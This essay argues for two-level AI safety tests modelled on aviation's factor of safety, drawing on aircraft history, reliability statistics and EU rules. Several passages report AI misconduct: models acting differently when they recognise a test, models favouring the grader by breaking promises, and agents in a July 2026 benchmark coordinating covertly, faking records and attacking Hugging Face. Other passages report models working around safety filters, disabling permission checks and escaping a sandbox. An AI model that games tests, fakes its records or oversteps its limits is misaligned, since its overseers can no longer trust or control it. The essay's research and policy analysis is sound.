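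Models may recognise extreme tests most easily, because these look least like ordinary work. One set of tests gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real emergencies and did not publish them in full (quoted in Willison, 2025). Upper-level tests are more likely than lower-level ones to have this problem.

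There is some evidence that recognising a test changes what models do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that Claude Fable 5.2 could complete by cheating. The model normally cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

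Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, found signs in 43 percent of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 percent. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

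Other results are mixed. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was a test made almost all of them less biased. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' behavior changes little when they say they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, may explain part of the disagreement. It argues that test awareness covers several abilities, and that a safety claim can mislead unless it specifies which one the researchers measured.

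Testers can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested by altering its internal activity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports an experiment on a model trained to add a certain kind of label to its code only during tests. Shifting the model's internal activity towards its pattern in real use reduced this behaviour.

Results from ordinary models are harder to interpret. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that suppressing test awareness made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some staged scenarios. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes a similar result for that model, which became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. This could mean that its normal test results were too favourable. But Anthropic also suggested that the model may use suspicion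 of a test to spot misuse, in which case suppressing that suspicion would make the model less safe than it is in real use. Suppression also requires access to the model's internals, and it had little effect on Opus 4.6's unexpressed awareness of being tested.

Two other remedies don't require altering the model. Testers can use a benchmark like the one by Li and colleagues to find out which of their tests are easy to recognise, and rewrite them. Developers can also monitor real use, which can reveal behaviour that a model doesn't show in tests, but only after people have started using the model. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found that it worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in rare cases, and started other agents with their permission checks disabled in very rare ones. Together these made up less than 0.01 percent of the model's monitored outputs.

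### Training that favours the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied one way training could make test results misleading. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developer wants, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the two kinds of model behave identically, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

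The researchers created a conflict by training two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they needed it to complete a coding task. The measure was

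gap = broken promises when the grader rewards completion − broken promises when it rewards honesty

The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. At an early stage, the copies broke their promise in 40 and 24 percent of runs. At a late stage, they did so in 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The gap also grew in a second task, in which the model could succeed by falsifying reports.

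The same trend appeared in harmless matters of coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become better at following any preference they read about. However, the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main tests.

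These were intermediate versions of a model, and the results may not apply beyond the tasks tested. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some detail of their documents favoured the grader, and they did not directly test how the models behave when nobody is grading them. Still, a model that is honest only because it expects honesty to score well would pass at both the lower and the upper level. Raising the multiple would not help, because the model's reason for behaving well may disappear after the test.

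A regulator could use the paired documents as a standalone test. The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority in nearly all comparisons, although the model trained to please users often still seemed to favour the grader. An outside tester would need permission to retrain copies of the developer's model. Removing a model's tendency to please the grader may be harder than measuring it, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets the same high score as one disposed to be honest.

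### The Comet and training on the test

A test can also change the thing it is testing. According to a letter in IMechE's *Readers letters*, de Havilland's engineers loaded the front section of a Comet's cabin to between one and two times its working pressure about 30 times. Later, concerned about fatigue, they applied 16,000 cycles of working pressure to the same section, which seemed to show that the cabin would last. The two Comets that broke up in 1954 did so after only 1,290 and 900 cycles.

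The heavy loads had made the test section more resistant to fatigue. When air pressure stretched the cabin, the stress was highest at the corners of the windows and other openings. The overloads stretched the metal at these corners past its yield point, while the metal around them stayed elastic. When the engineers released the pressure, the elastic metal sprang back and left the stretched corners under compression. In later cycles, the pressure had to overcome this compression before it could put the corners under tension.

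For example, if working pressure normally put a tension of 300 megapascals on a corner and the overload left a compression of 100 megapascals, the peak tension in later cycles would be 200 megapascals. Cracks start later and grow more slowly at lower tension. The aeroplanes in service had never been overloaded this way, so their corners took the full tension on every flight.

The overload test correctly showed that the cabin could hold twice its working pressure for a short time. But it could not show how many times the cabin could be filled to its working pressure before failing, and it invalidated the later test meant to measure that. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* explains that in 1956 British rules began to require fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

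An AI developer risks a similar mistake if it trains a model on the attacks that succeeded in a stress test, then repeats the test. The repeated test uses the same attacks that the developer has just trained the model to resist, so it exaggerates how well the model would resist other attacks. The comparison isn't exact, because the overloads strengthened only one test cabin, whereas retraining changes every copy that the developer releases. Customers therefore get a model that resists those attacks better.

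A set of tests that the developer has not used in training is the equivalent of a fresh cabin. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for this reason. Their results also show why familiar questions make poor tests. In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail the researchers had changed. A model can't learn the exact cases if the tests stay secret, but it may still learn what tests generally look like. Once a developer has retrained the model on the failures, the regulator needs a new set.

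Unlike de Havilland, AI testers can save a copy of an agent, including its memory, before the upper test and use that copy for the lower test. Nothing that happens under heavier pressure can then affect the result of the lower test.

### Identical copies and changing versions

Copies of an AI model have identical weights, so they do not vary in strength as aeroplanes of the same model do, but they also share any weakness. A badly made wing puts one aeroplane at risk, whereas a message that gets the refund agent to pay a fraudster may work in a thousand shops on the same day.

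Using models from different companies reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed on the same variant, though they made few mistakes on the other three questions. The developer therefore needs both a strong model and a quick way to block a newly discovered attack everywhere.

Testers and customers may be using different systems even when the model weights are identical. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold with two sets of safeguards. Fable has the stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A test of Mythos therefore does not show how well Fable's safeguards work. Conversely, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, outside testers of the earlier Fable 5 could not fully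 evaluate the model because the system refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Instructions and settings also affect how safely and reliably a system behaves. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its own website made Mythos 5.1 handle harmful requests better. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered all 16 questions in a family correctly 67.6 percent of the time at its highest reasoning effort, but 35.3 percent at low effort. A customer who chooses low effort to save money could be using a much less reliable system than the one that passed.

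New versions come out faster than most certification processes could handle. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The score on the 16-answer measure improved greatly, from 49.7 to 73.7 percent, but in peralice's experiment the new version also reacted much more strongly to being told about a test. New tools can change a system's risks without any new training. If a shop lets its refund agent read web pages after the agent has passed its test, attackers can hide instructions for it in those pages, which they could not do before.

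A certificate should therefore name the model version, safeguards, instructions, effort setting and tools, and the developer should repeat the tests when any of them changes. Automation makes this practical for small changes. For a new model or tool, people would also need to attack the system again.

### When the test itself does harm

If a wing breaks in a static test, the steel frame and the building around it contain the damage. In July 2026, an AI test did serious harm outside the test environment. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses, when hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

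*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, describes an incident in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of their tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's developers had not intended, and the agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they all shared a server for installing software and could leave each other messages by creating folders on it. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

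The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success. But they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check the record of their work to see how they had obtained the codes. So they tried to learn more about the scoring system, alter the software they were attacking and falsify their own records. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, another agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring system, rather than steal answers.

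The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly took part. The test measured hacking skill, but its impossible tasks also put the agents under operational pressure, which an upper-level test would apply deliberately.

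The agents also faked actions in at least 96 of the about 1,300 records that METR examined, for example by making one command appear to run while a different one ran. The fakes METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out larger ones that it had missed. A tester who relied on such records could pass a system that had failed.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents to analyse much of the material. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. METR says these removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

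The incident suggests that testers should make sure agents share no server they could communicate through, and keep the records where no agent can change them. They should also look for impossible tasks in advance, and stop the whole test when one agent leaves its permitted area. Isolation alone may not be enough, because a strong agent can find a gap that its testers missed. Anthropic reported that during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a weakness in its test environment to read files beyond it, although the company rated the incident low severity.

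The Decoder reported that, after the attack, METR called for independent investigations into how training causes such behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes. METR's own investigation did not cover OpenAI's fixes, so it provides no evidence that they work. A regulator that requires tests beyond the expected pressure should therefore approve the test environment before the test begins.

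## How large the multiple would have to be and what it would cost

A regulator has to decide how far beyond the expected pressure to test a system. Aviation's factor of 1.5 suited the way pilots already flew, but AI has no comparable record. The right multiple depends on how quickly pressures become rarer as they increase, how many trials testers can run and how much harm a failure would do. The calculations below are illustrative except where a source is cited.

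### How fast extreme pressure becomes rare

Zipay and colleagues use a simple model to show what a factor of safety achieves. They assume that loads follow a bell curve, that limit load is a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean, and that every structure breaks at exactly ultimate load. If the mean is zero and limit load is at 3 standard deviations, a factor of 1.5 puts ultimate load at 4.5. A single load then has about a 1.35 in 1,000 chance of exceeding limit load and about a 3.4 in a million chance of exceeding ultimate load. In this model, the structure is therefore about 400 times less likely to break under a single load than if it broke at limit load.

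The same factor achieves less if limit load is set lower. With limit load at 2 standard deviations, ultimate load is at 3, and exceeding it is only 17 times rarer than exceeding limit load. With limit load at 4, ultimate load is at 6, and exceeding it is about 32,000 times rarer. A multiple therefore can't make up for a careless estimate of the lower level.

A bell curve also falls off very quickly. In an exponential pattern, each equal step up in load divides the probability by the same number. In a power law, the load has to double each time to divide the probability by the same number, which leaves far more extreme cases. With an exponent of 2, the chance of exceeding a load x is proportional to 1/x², so multiplying the load by 1.5 only reduces the chance to 1/1.5², or 44 percent, of its earlier value.

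The table starts each pattern with a 1.35 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the lower level:

| Pattern of extreme loads | Chance of exceeding 1.5 times the lower level | Multiple needed to reach 3.4 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 3.4 in a million | 1.5 |
| Exponential | 50 in a million | 1.9 |
| Power law, exponent 3 | 400 in a million | 7.3 |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 600 in a million | 20 |

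The effort behind attacks on AI systems probably follows something closer to a power law than a bell curve, because a few groups have thousands of times the budget of a hobbyist. But a developer may not have enough data to tell which it follows. In the refund example, 1 in 1,000 fraudsters makes more than 200 attempts, and the shop wants the number that only 1 in 100,000 exceeds. If the share of fraudsters falls tenfold with every further 100 attempts, that number is 400, a multiple of 2. If the share falls tenfold with every doubling of attempts, it is 800, a multiple of 4.

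The same problem occurs in structural engineering. *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability* (Elishakoff, 2001) defines the safety factor as average strength divided by average stress, and calculates how large it must be for a given reliability. If strength is fixed and stress follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percent of its average, a factor of 1.3 reduces the chance of failure to one in a billion. If stress follows an exponential distribution instead, even 90 percent reliability requires a factor of 2.3, and 95 percent requires 3.

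Sometimes no factor is large enough. If stress and strength both follow bell curves, the gap between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is

β = (s − 1) / √(v² + s² × w²)

where s is the safety factor, v the relative spread of the stress and w the relative spread of the strength. As s grows, β approaches 1/w and can go no higher. If strength varies by 20 percent, β can't exceed 5, so the chance of failure stays above about 3 in 10 million however large the factor. This exact limit comes partly from the bell curve, which allows a few parts to have no strength at all. But the underlying problem also applies to AI. If a model sometimes fails at random under light pressure, a higher upper level does nothing to remove those failures.

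### How many clean trials are enough

If the refund agent treats each attempt as a fresh conversation, the extra 100 attempts in the upper test only make the sample 1.5 times as large, which adds very little evidence.

Suppose testers run N independent trials that represent real use and see no failures. A system with failure rate p would pass all N trials with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate of about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 warning by Hanley and Lippman-Hand that seeing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk.

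If the developer expects n attempts in service and runs 1.5n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(1.5n), or 2/n. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in service is

1 − (1 − 2/n)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−2) ≈ 86 percent

The real failure rate may be much lower, but the test hasn't shown that it is. If the developer runs m × n trials, the chance it can't rule out is about 1 − e^(−3/m):

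| Clean trials | Chance of a failure in service that the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 1.5n | 86% |
| 10n | 26% |
| 58n | 5% |
| 300n | 1% |

A regulator that wants the chance of a failure in service to be at most 5 percent needs about 58 trials for each expected attempt. A limit of 1 percent requires about 300 trials for each expected attempt.

To pass reliably, a system also has to be much better than the requirement. If its true chance of failing in service is 0.5 percent, a tenth of a 5 percent target, it still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 58n trials. If the regulator allows one failure, the developer needs about 92n trials for the same assurance.

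*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a program fails no more than once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure. Mathematical proof can reduce that number. If a proof covers all but 1 percent of what the program will encounter, 30 million runs sampled from that 1 percent are enough. Nobody can yet prove much about what a large language model will say, but a hard limit on an agent's actions can also reduce the testing needed. For example, testers don't need to check whether an agent would send 5,000 pounds if the payment system can't send more than 50.

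### Tasks with several steps, and failures nobody has listed

When a disaster takes several steps, the risk can grow much faster than the number of attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to pass k milestones to complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. It succeeds at each milestone with a small probability p. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing within B attempts is about B × p^k. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about (B × p)^k / k!. With four milestones, 1.5 times as many attempts raise the risk by a factor of 1.5 if the agent has to start over and about 5 if it keeps its progress.

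They apply this to a published test in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Suppose a developer wants to be 97.5 percent confident that the chance of finishing the task is at most 1 percent. The 40 failures would cover up to 185 attempts if each failure erases the agent's progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps it. Both figures rely on an assumption the test doesn't check, that the agent is never more likely to succeed in service than it was from the testers' prepared starting points.

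Testers may also want to know how likely they are to meet a kind of failure they have never seen. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a method that updates an upper bound on this probability after every trial, so a developer can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. They tried it on records of real coding agents, with 538 kinds of failure. To bring the bound below 10 percent, they needed an average of 3,045 sessions, each correctly judged as failed or not. When a cheap AI judge labelled most of the sessions, they needed only 896 correct judgements but 8,943 sessions.

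Even a 10 percent chance of a new kind of failure is high for a system with many users. Li and colleagues also point out that no useful bound can be set before testing starts, because there could always be so many rare kinds of failure that testers have seen almost none of them. A regulator therefore can't choose one number of trials that is enough for every system.

### Learning more from each trial

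Testers need fewer trials if they measure how close each one came to failure. Suppose a developer expects 10,000 requests in service and tests 1,000. If it samples one answer to each and sees no failures, it can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. If it instead measures the probability that each request elicits a failure, and the average is 1 in a million, it can estimate the chance of a failure in service at about 1 percent. Without measuring those probabilities, it would need 3 million trials with no failures to support the same figure.

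The saving depends on the sample containing the requests most likely to cause failures. If one request in 10,000 has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a failure, those requests alone raise the average chance of failure to more than 1 in 100,000, and a sample of 1,000 would miss them 90 percent of the time. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues extrapolate to such requests, but with large errors, so a standard that relies on them should allow for those errors.

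Measuring very small probabilities is also difficult. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried to estimate how often random inputs would make a small model produce a particular word or word fragment when the true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Like Eshra and colleagues, they worked in stages, but they moved the model's internal state towards the rare output instead of generating new prompts.

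Some older methods search for inputs that produce the rare output. For the rarest outputs they often found none and gave an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for safety. Another method tended to overestimate, which Parulekar and Liu suggest auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer. Their models had only one to four layers, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that companies sell.

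### Fixed factors or explicit probabilities

If regulators care about the chance of failure, they could regulate it directly and drop the multiple. Engineers and philosophers have argued about this for decades. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sort 24 safety principles into the four groups that also appear in Varshney's work on machine learning. They argue that the distinction between risk (known odds) and uncertainty (unknown odds) makes these principles easier to understand.

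The case for using probabilities is that engineers can't tell from a fixed factor alone how much safety it provides. A factor of 1.5 may make a failure 400 times rarer or only about twice as rare, as the table of load patterns shows. Elishakoff argues that engineers should choose a reliability and derive the factor from it, because they would then see where a structure is needlessly strong and where it is too weak. He quotes the engineer Freudenthal, who thought it absurd to keep refining the analysis of stress and then compare the result with a limit obtained by dividing by "dubious empirical numbers". The publisher of Elishakoff's *Safety Factors and Reliability* (2004) also writes in its description of the book that safety factors "can create a false feeling of security".

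The case for fixed factors is that the probabilities themselves may be wrong. Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) lists five things safety factors are meant to cover: higher loads than expected, worse materials, imperfect theories of failure, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe the first two with probabilities, but they rarely have enough data on the extremes, so two curves may fit the same measurements equally well yet give very different chances of an extreme event. The other three are even harder to assign probabilities to, since a calculation can't easily include the chance that it is itself mistaken.

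Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis finds that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved, so the money would do more good elsewhere. He argues that a good engineer should still install them, because the analysis could be wrong and the result would be a disaster.

This is a strong argument against relying on a calculated probability alone, but it doesn't show that 1.5 or any other factor is right. The best evidence for a particular factor is experience. Verderaime (1992), in *Structural Deterministic Safety Factors Selection Criteria and Verification*, calls the choice of factors "arbitrary and subjective", yet credits the method with decades of success and notes that designers of any skill level can use it. Probabilistic methods need much better data and models. A new multiple for AI would be just as arbitrary and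 would have no record of success to support it.

Most of these writers want to use both approaches. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) consider probabilities especially useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate. Elishakoff also thinks the two can "peacefully coexist", but with reliability as the main concept. Hansson and Elishakoff still disagree about what to do when a calculation shows that a margin is unnecessary. Hansson would keep the margin, while Elishakoff's approach would allow a smaller one.

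Aviation regulators lower the factor of safety when a system failure is rare enough, but the FAA doesn't let a manufacturer ignore a single failure because it is calculated to be improbable. Similarly, an AI regulator could set a permitted rate for common misbehaviour, which developers can already predict fairly well. But it should require several independent safeguards against attacks, even if the estimated risk is tiny.

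### What larger margins cost

The best figures on the burden of extra safeguards come from Anthropic's filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and needed 23.7 percent more computing. In a million conversations, that increase in refusals would mean 3,800 extra refusals. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared several newer designs with a system of the earlier kind in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They counted an attack as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

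| System | Serious attacks found per 100,000 red-team queries | Computing cost (earlier system = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 1.9 | 1 |
| One filter that reads both together | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| A cheap filter, with a better one for suspicious cases | 0.9 | about 0.3 |
| The same, using the model's internal activity | lowest of the four | about 0.04 |

At first, halving the rate of serious attacks took 50 percent more computing. Better design then made the filters stronger and cut the computing they needed by a factor of about 40. The final version flagged only 0.05 percent of real traffic. The comparison of attack rates is rough, because the forbidden questions changed between tests and testers found only two serious attacks on the single filter. Still, the results suggest that a regulator shouldn't assume a larger margin will always require more computing.

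These filters cover a narrow set of topics that few customers ask about. Filters for fraud or computer security would receive many more legitimate requests that look like attacks, so the same strictness could cause far more wrong refusals. For a given design, a stricter filter also blocks more honest users.

Published figures for delay and cost are scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of red teaming on the final system. If 20 people worked 40 hours a week at $100 an hour, 1,700 hours would take about two weeks and cost $170,000. A test 1.5 times as long would take about a week more. A test 58 times as long would take more than two years and cost nearly $10 million. By comparison, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only about ten weeks after publishing the system card for Fable 5.1. Automated tests are faster, but even at one cent each, three billion runs would cost $30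 million.

Testers' skill may also matter more than their hours. In the bounty programme for the two-stage filter, nobody found a single attack that got all eight questions answered in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts outside the programme found such attacks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A standard that multiplies the hours without specifying the testers' skill could raise the cost and still miss the worst weaknesses.

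Testing can also reduce the margin a system needs. Park, Kim and Haftka (2011), in *Being Conservative with a Limited Number of Structural Tests*, simulated aircraft parts designed with different numbers of tests. For the same probability of failure, a part designed without tests of structural elements was 3.7 percent heavier than one designed with three. Two more tests saved another 1.3 percent. An AI developer might similarly use better tests to learn which safeguards it can relax for honest users, although each round of testing would probably help less than the last.

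### Whether the multiple should rise with the harm

A wrongly paid refund costs a shop 20 pounds, while instructions for a weapon could kill thousands of people. It seems natural to require a larger multiple in the second case. Similarly, according to *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, some building rules can include an extra factor that depends on the extent to which people are in or near the structure.

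When NASA wrote a common standard in the 1990s, engineers from both crewed and robotic spacecraft programmes agreed on the same minimum factor of 1.4 for metal structures. Zipay and colleagues explain that a lower factor for robotic craft would have saved too little weight to justify the added risk. This reasoning supports a single factor where extra strength has little downside. It is weaker for AI, because strict safeguards on harmless topics would annoy many users for little benefit.

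A regulator could set the permitted probability of failure according to the harm and then work out the multiple for each kind of pressure. The multiples would vary widely. If pressure follows a bell curve and the lower level is at 3 standard deviations, a multiple of about 1.2 gives a level that is exceeded one-tenth as often. Under a power law with an exponent of 2, the same reduction requires a multiple of about 3.2. For test volume, lowering the permitted chance of a failure from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the number of clean trials required from 300n to 3,000n.

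General-purpose models complicate this, because the same model may answer questions about refunds and about viruses. A single multiple for the whole model would have to be large enough for the most dangerous use, and it would apply to every customer. The regulator would do better to set requirements by type of harm, so that the strictest tests and filters apply only to the topics that need them. Developers would then have a reason to understate how dangerous a topic is, so the regulator would have to define the categories itself.

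For the worst harms, adding another safeguard may be more useful than raising the multiple. Under a power law with an exponent of 2, raising the multiple from 1.5 to 2 lowers the chance of exceeding the upper level by 44 percent. Adding a filter that misses 1 percent of what gets past the other safeguards would lower the risk by 99 percent, and even one that misses half would lower it by 50 percent.

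## Who would set the test levels, and what present rules require

A two-level standard needs someone to choose the lower level and the multiple, and someone to check that a system has passed. In aviation, a public authority chooses the levels, and the manufacturer runs most of the tests under the authority's supervision. The AI rules now in force mostly leave the choice of levels to the company that makes the system.

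### How aviation divides the work

The FAA and EASA publish the load conditions and the factor of safety, which are the same for every manufacturer. A company that wants to sell a new airliner applies for a type certificate, which approves the design. The company and the authority agree on a plan that lists each rule and how the company will show compliance, by calculation, testing or both. The company's engineers then work out the loads, build the test airframe and, if necessary, break it. The authority's engineers read the reports, watch some of the tests and decide whether to issue the certificate.

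The FAA has too few engineers to check every drawing, so it has long let private individuals make some of the checks for it. It can authorise a company such as Boeing to run a unit whose members, though paid by the company, approve parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf.

Delegation leaves little room for abuse in a static test, because the wing either holds ultimate load or breaks. It is riskier when an approval depends on someone's judgement, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false sensor reading led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and start to correct it within about four seconds. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds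 in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. The committee blamed a conflict of interest in the delegation system and poor oversight by the FAA. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA more control over who may act for it and set penalties for managers who interfere with those employees.

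The weak point in the 737 MAX was an assumption that the regulator had not checked, not the aircraft's structure, so a larger factor of safety would not have prevented the crashes. An AI standard would contain many such assumptions. A developer's own staff could reliably determine whether the refund agent withstood 300 attempts, but someone independent should check the estimate that fraudsters make at most 200, and check whether a person is available when the agent asks for help.

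### The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice

The existing rule closest to a two-level standard is a code for companies that make general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts and published in July 2025, which companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to the few most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

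Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the chapter's requirements as numbered measures. Under Measure 4.1, a developer divides each systemic risk into tiers, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin when it does so. The margin has to allow for three things:

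- the risk may grow after the assessment, for example because the model becomes more capable
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to bring out everything the model can do
- the safeguards may not hold, for example because someone gets around them or switches them off

The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 60 percent of a set of virology tasks. It thinks its tests may understate the model's ability by 10 percentage points, and that better tools could add another 10 points after release. It should then act when the measured score reaches 40 percent. This margin is a difference between two levels of ability and doesn't measure how much pressure the safeguards can take. The ratio of 1.5 between the two scores is also meaningless, because the tasks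 are not equally difficult.

As with an aircraft's factor of safety, several teams could rely on the same reserve. If the developer in this example also expected the 20 points to make up for a leaky filter, the margin would be too small. A separate allowance for each uncertainty would prevent this.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or attempts to retrain the model. The developer must consider how it will release the model, since a model that anyone can download will face harsher attacks than one behind an account system. But the measure doesn't specify how much effort the testers should make. The developer also doesn't need to describe the risk in numbers, because Measure 3.4 allows words such as "moderate" or "critical", which form only an ordinal scale.

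Measure 7.2 requires the developer to report its margins to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before it puts a model on the market. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. Stating those conditions is close to setting an expiry date, which an estimate of the worst attack needs. The report must also describe how people are expected to use the model and include the results of relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Much of this information is confidential, so outsiders cannot easily compare companies' margins.

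Several requirements would help with tests at a stated level. The developer must give independent evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so they can test the model and its filters separately. It may not train a model on the evaluators' tests without their permission, which reduces the risk that a model is trained on a test and then given the same test again. It normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days.

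The Code could therefore include a numerical test level without much rewriting. A developer that expects real attackers to spend 1,000 hours on its filter could report that the filter withstood 3,000 hours of attack by testers with a stated level of skill. The Commission's page mentions a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. This group could agree on units and methods. The Code also expects developers' evaluations to be at least state of the art, so a level that most companies had adopted could become hard for the others to ignore.

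The Code can't impose a number on every company. A developer may choose not to sign and show compliance in another way, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof that a signatory complies with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, access models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026. These powers enforce the Act's general duties, which don't specify a multiple.

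### High-risk systems under Article 15

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in a machine. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Developers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to faults and errors, using backups if necessary, and protect it against corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

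The article does not set the levels, but it directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing technical standards to support the Act. Those standards would be a natural place to set the levels, because the bodies can revise them without changing the law. The expected pressure would be easier to set for a high-risk system than for a general chatbot. A hospital's X-ray classifier, for example, has known users, a known purpose and a limited range of scanners.

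An EU amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay leaves more time to test possible levels, but until the duties apply, most developers have little legal reason to meet one.

### Numbers in company frameworks

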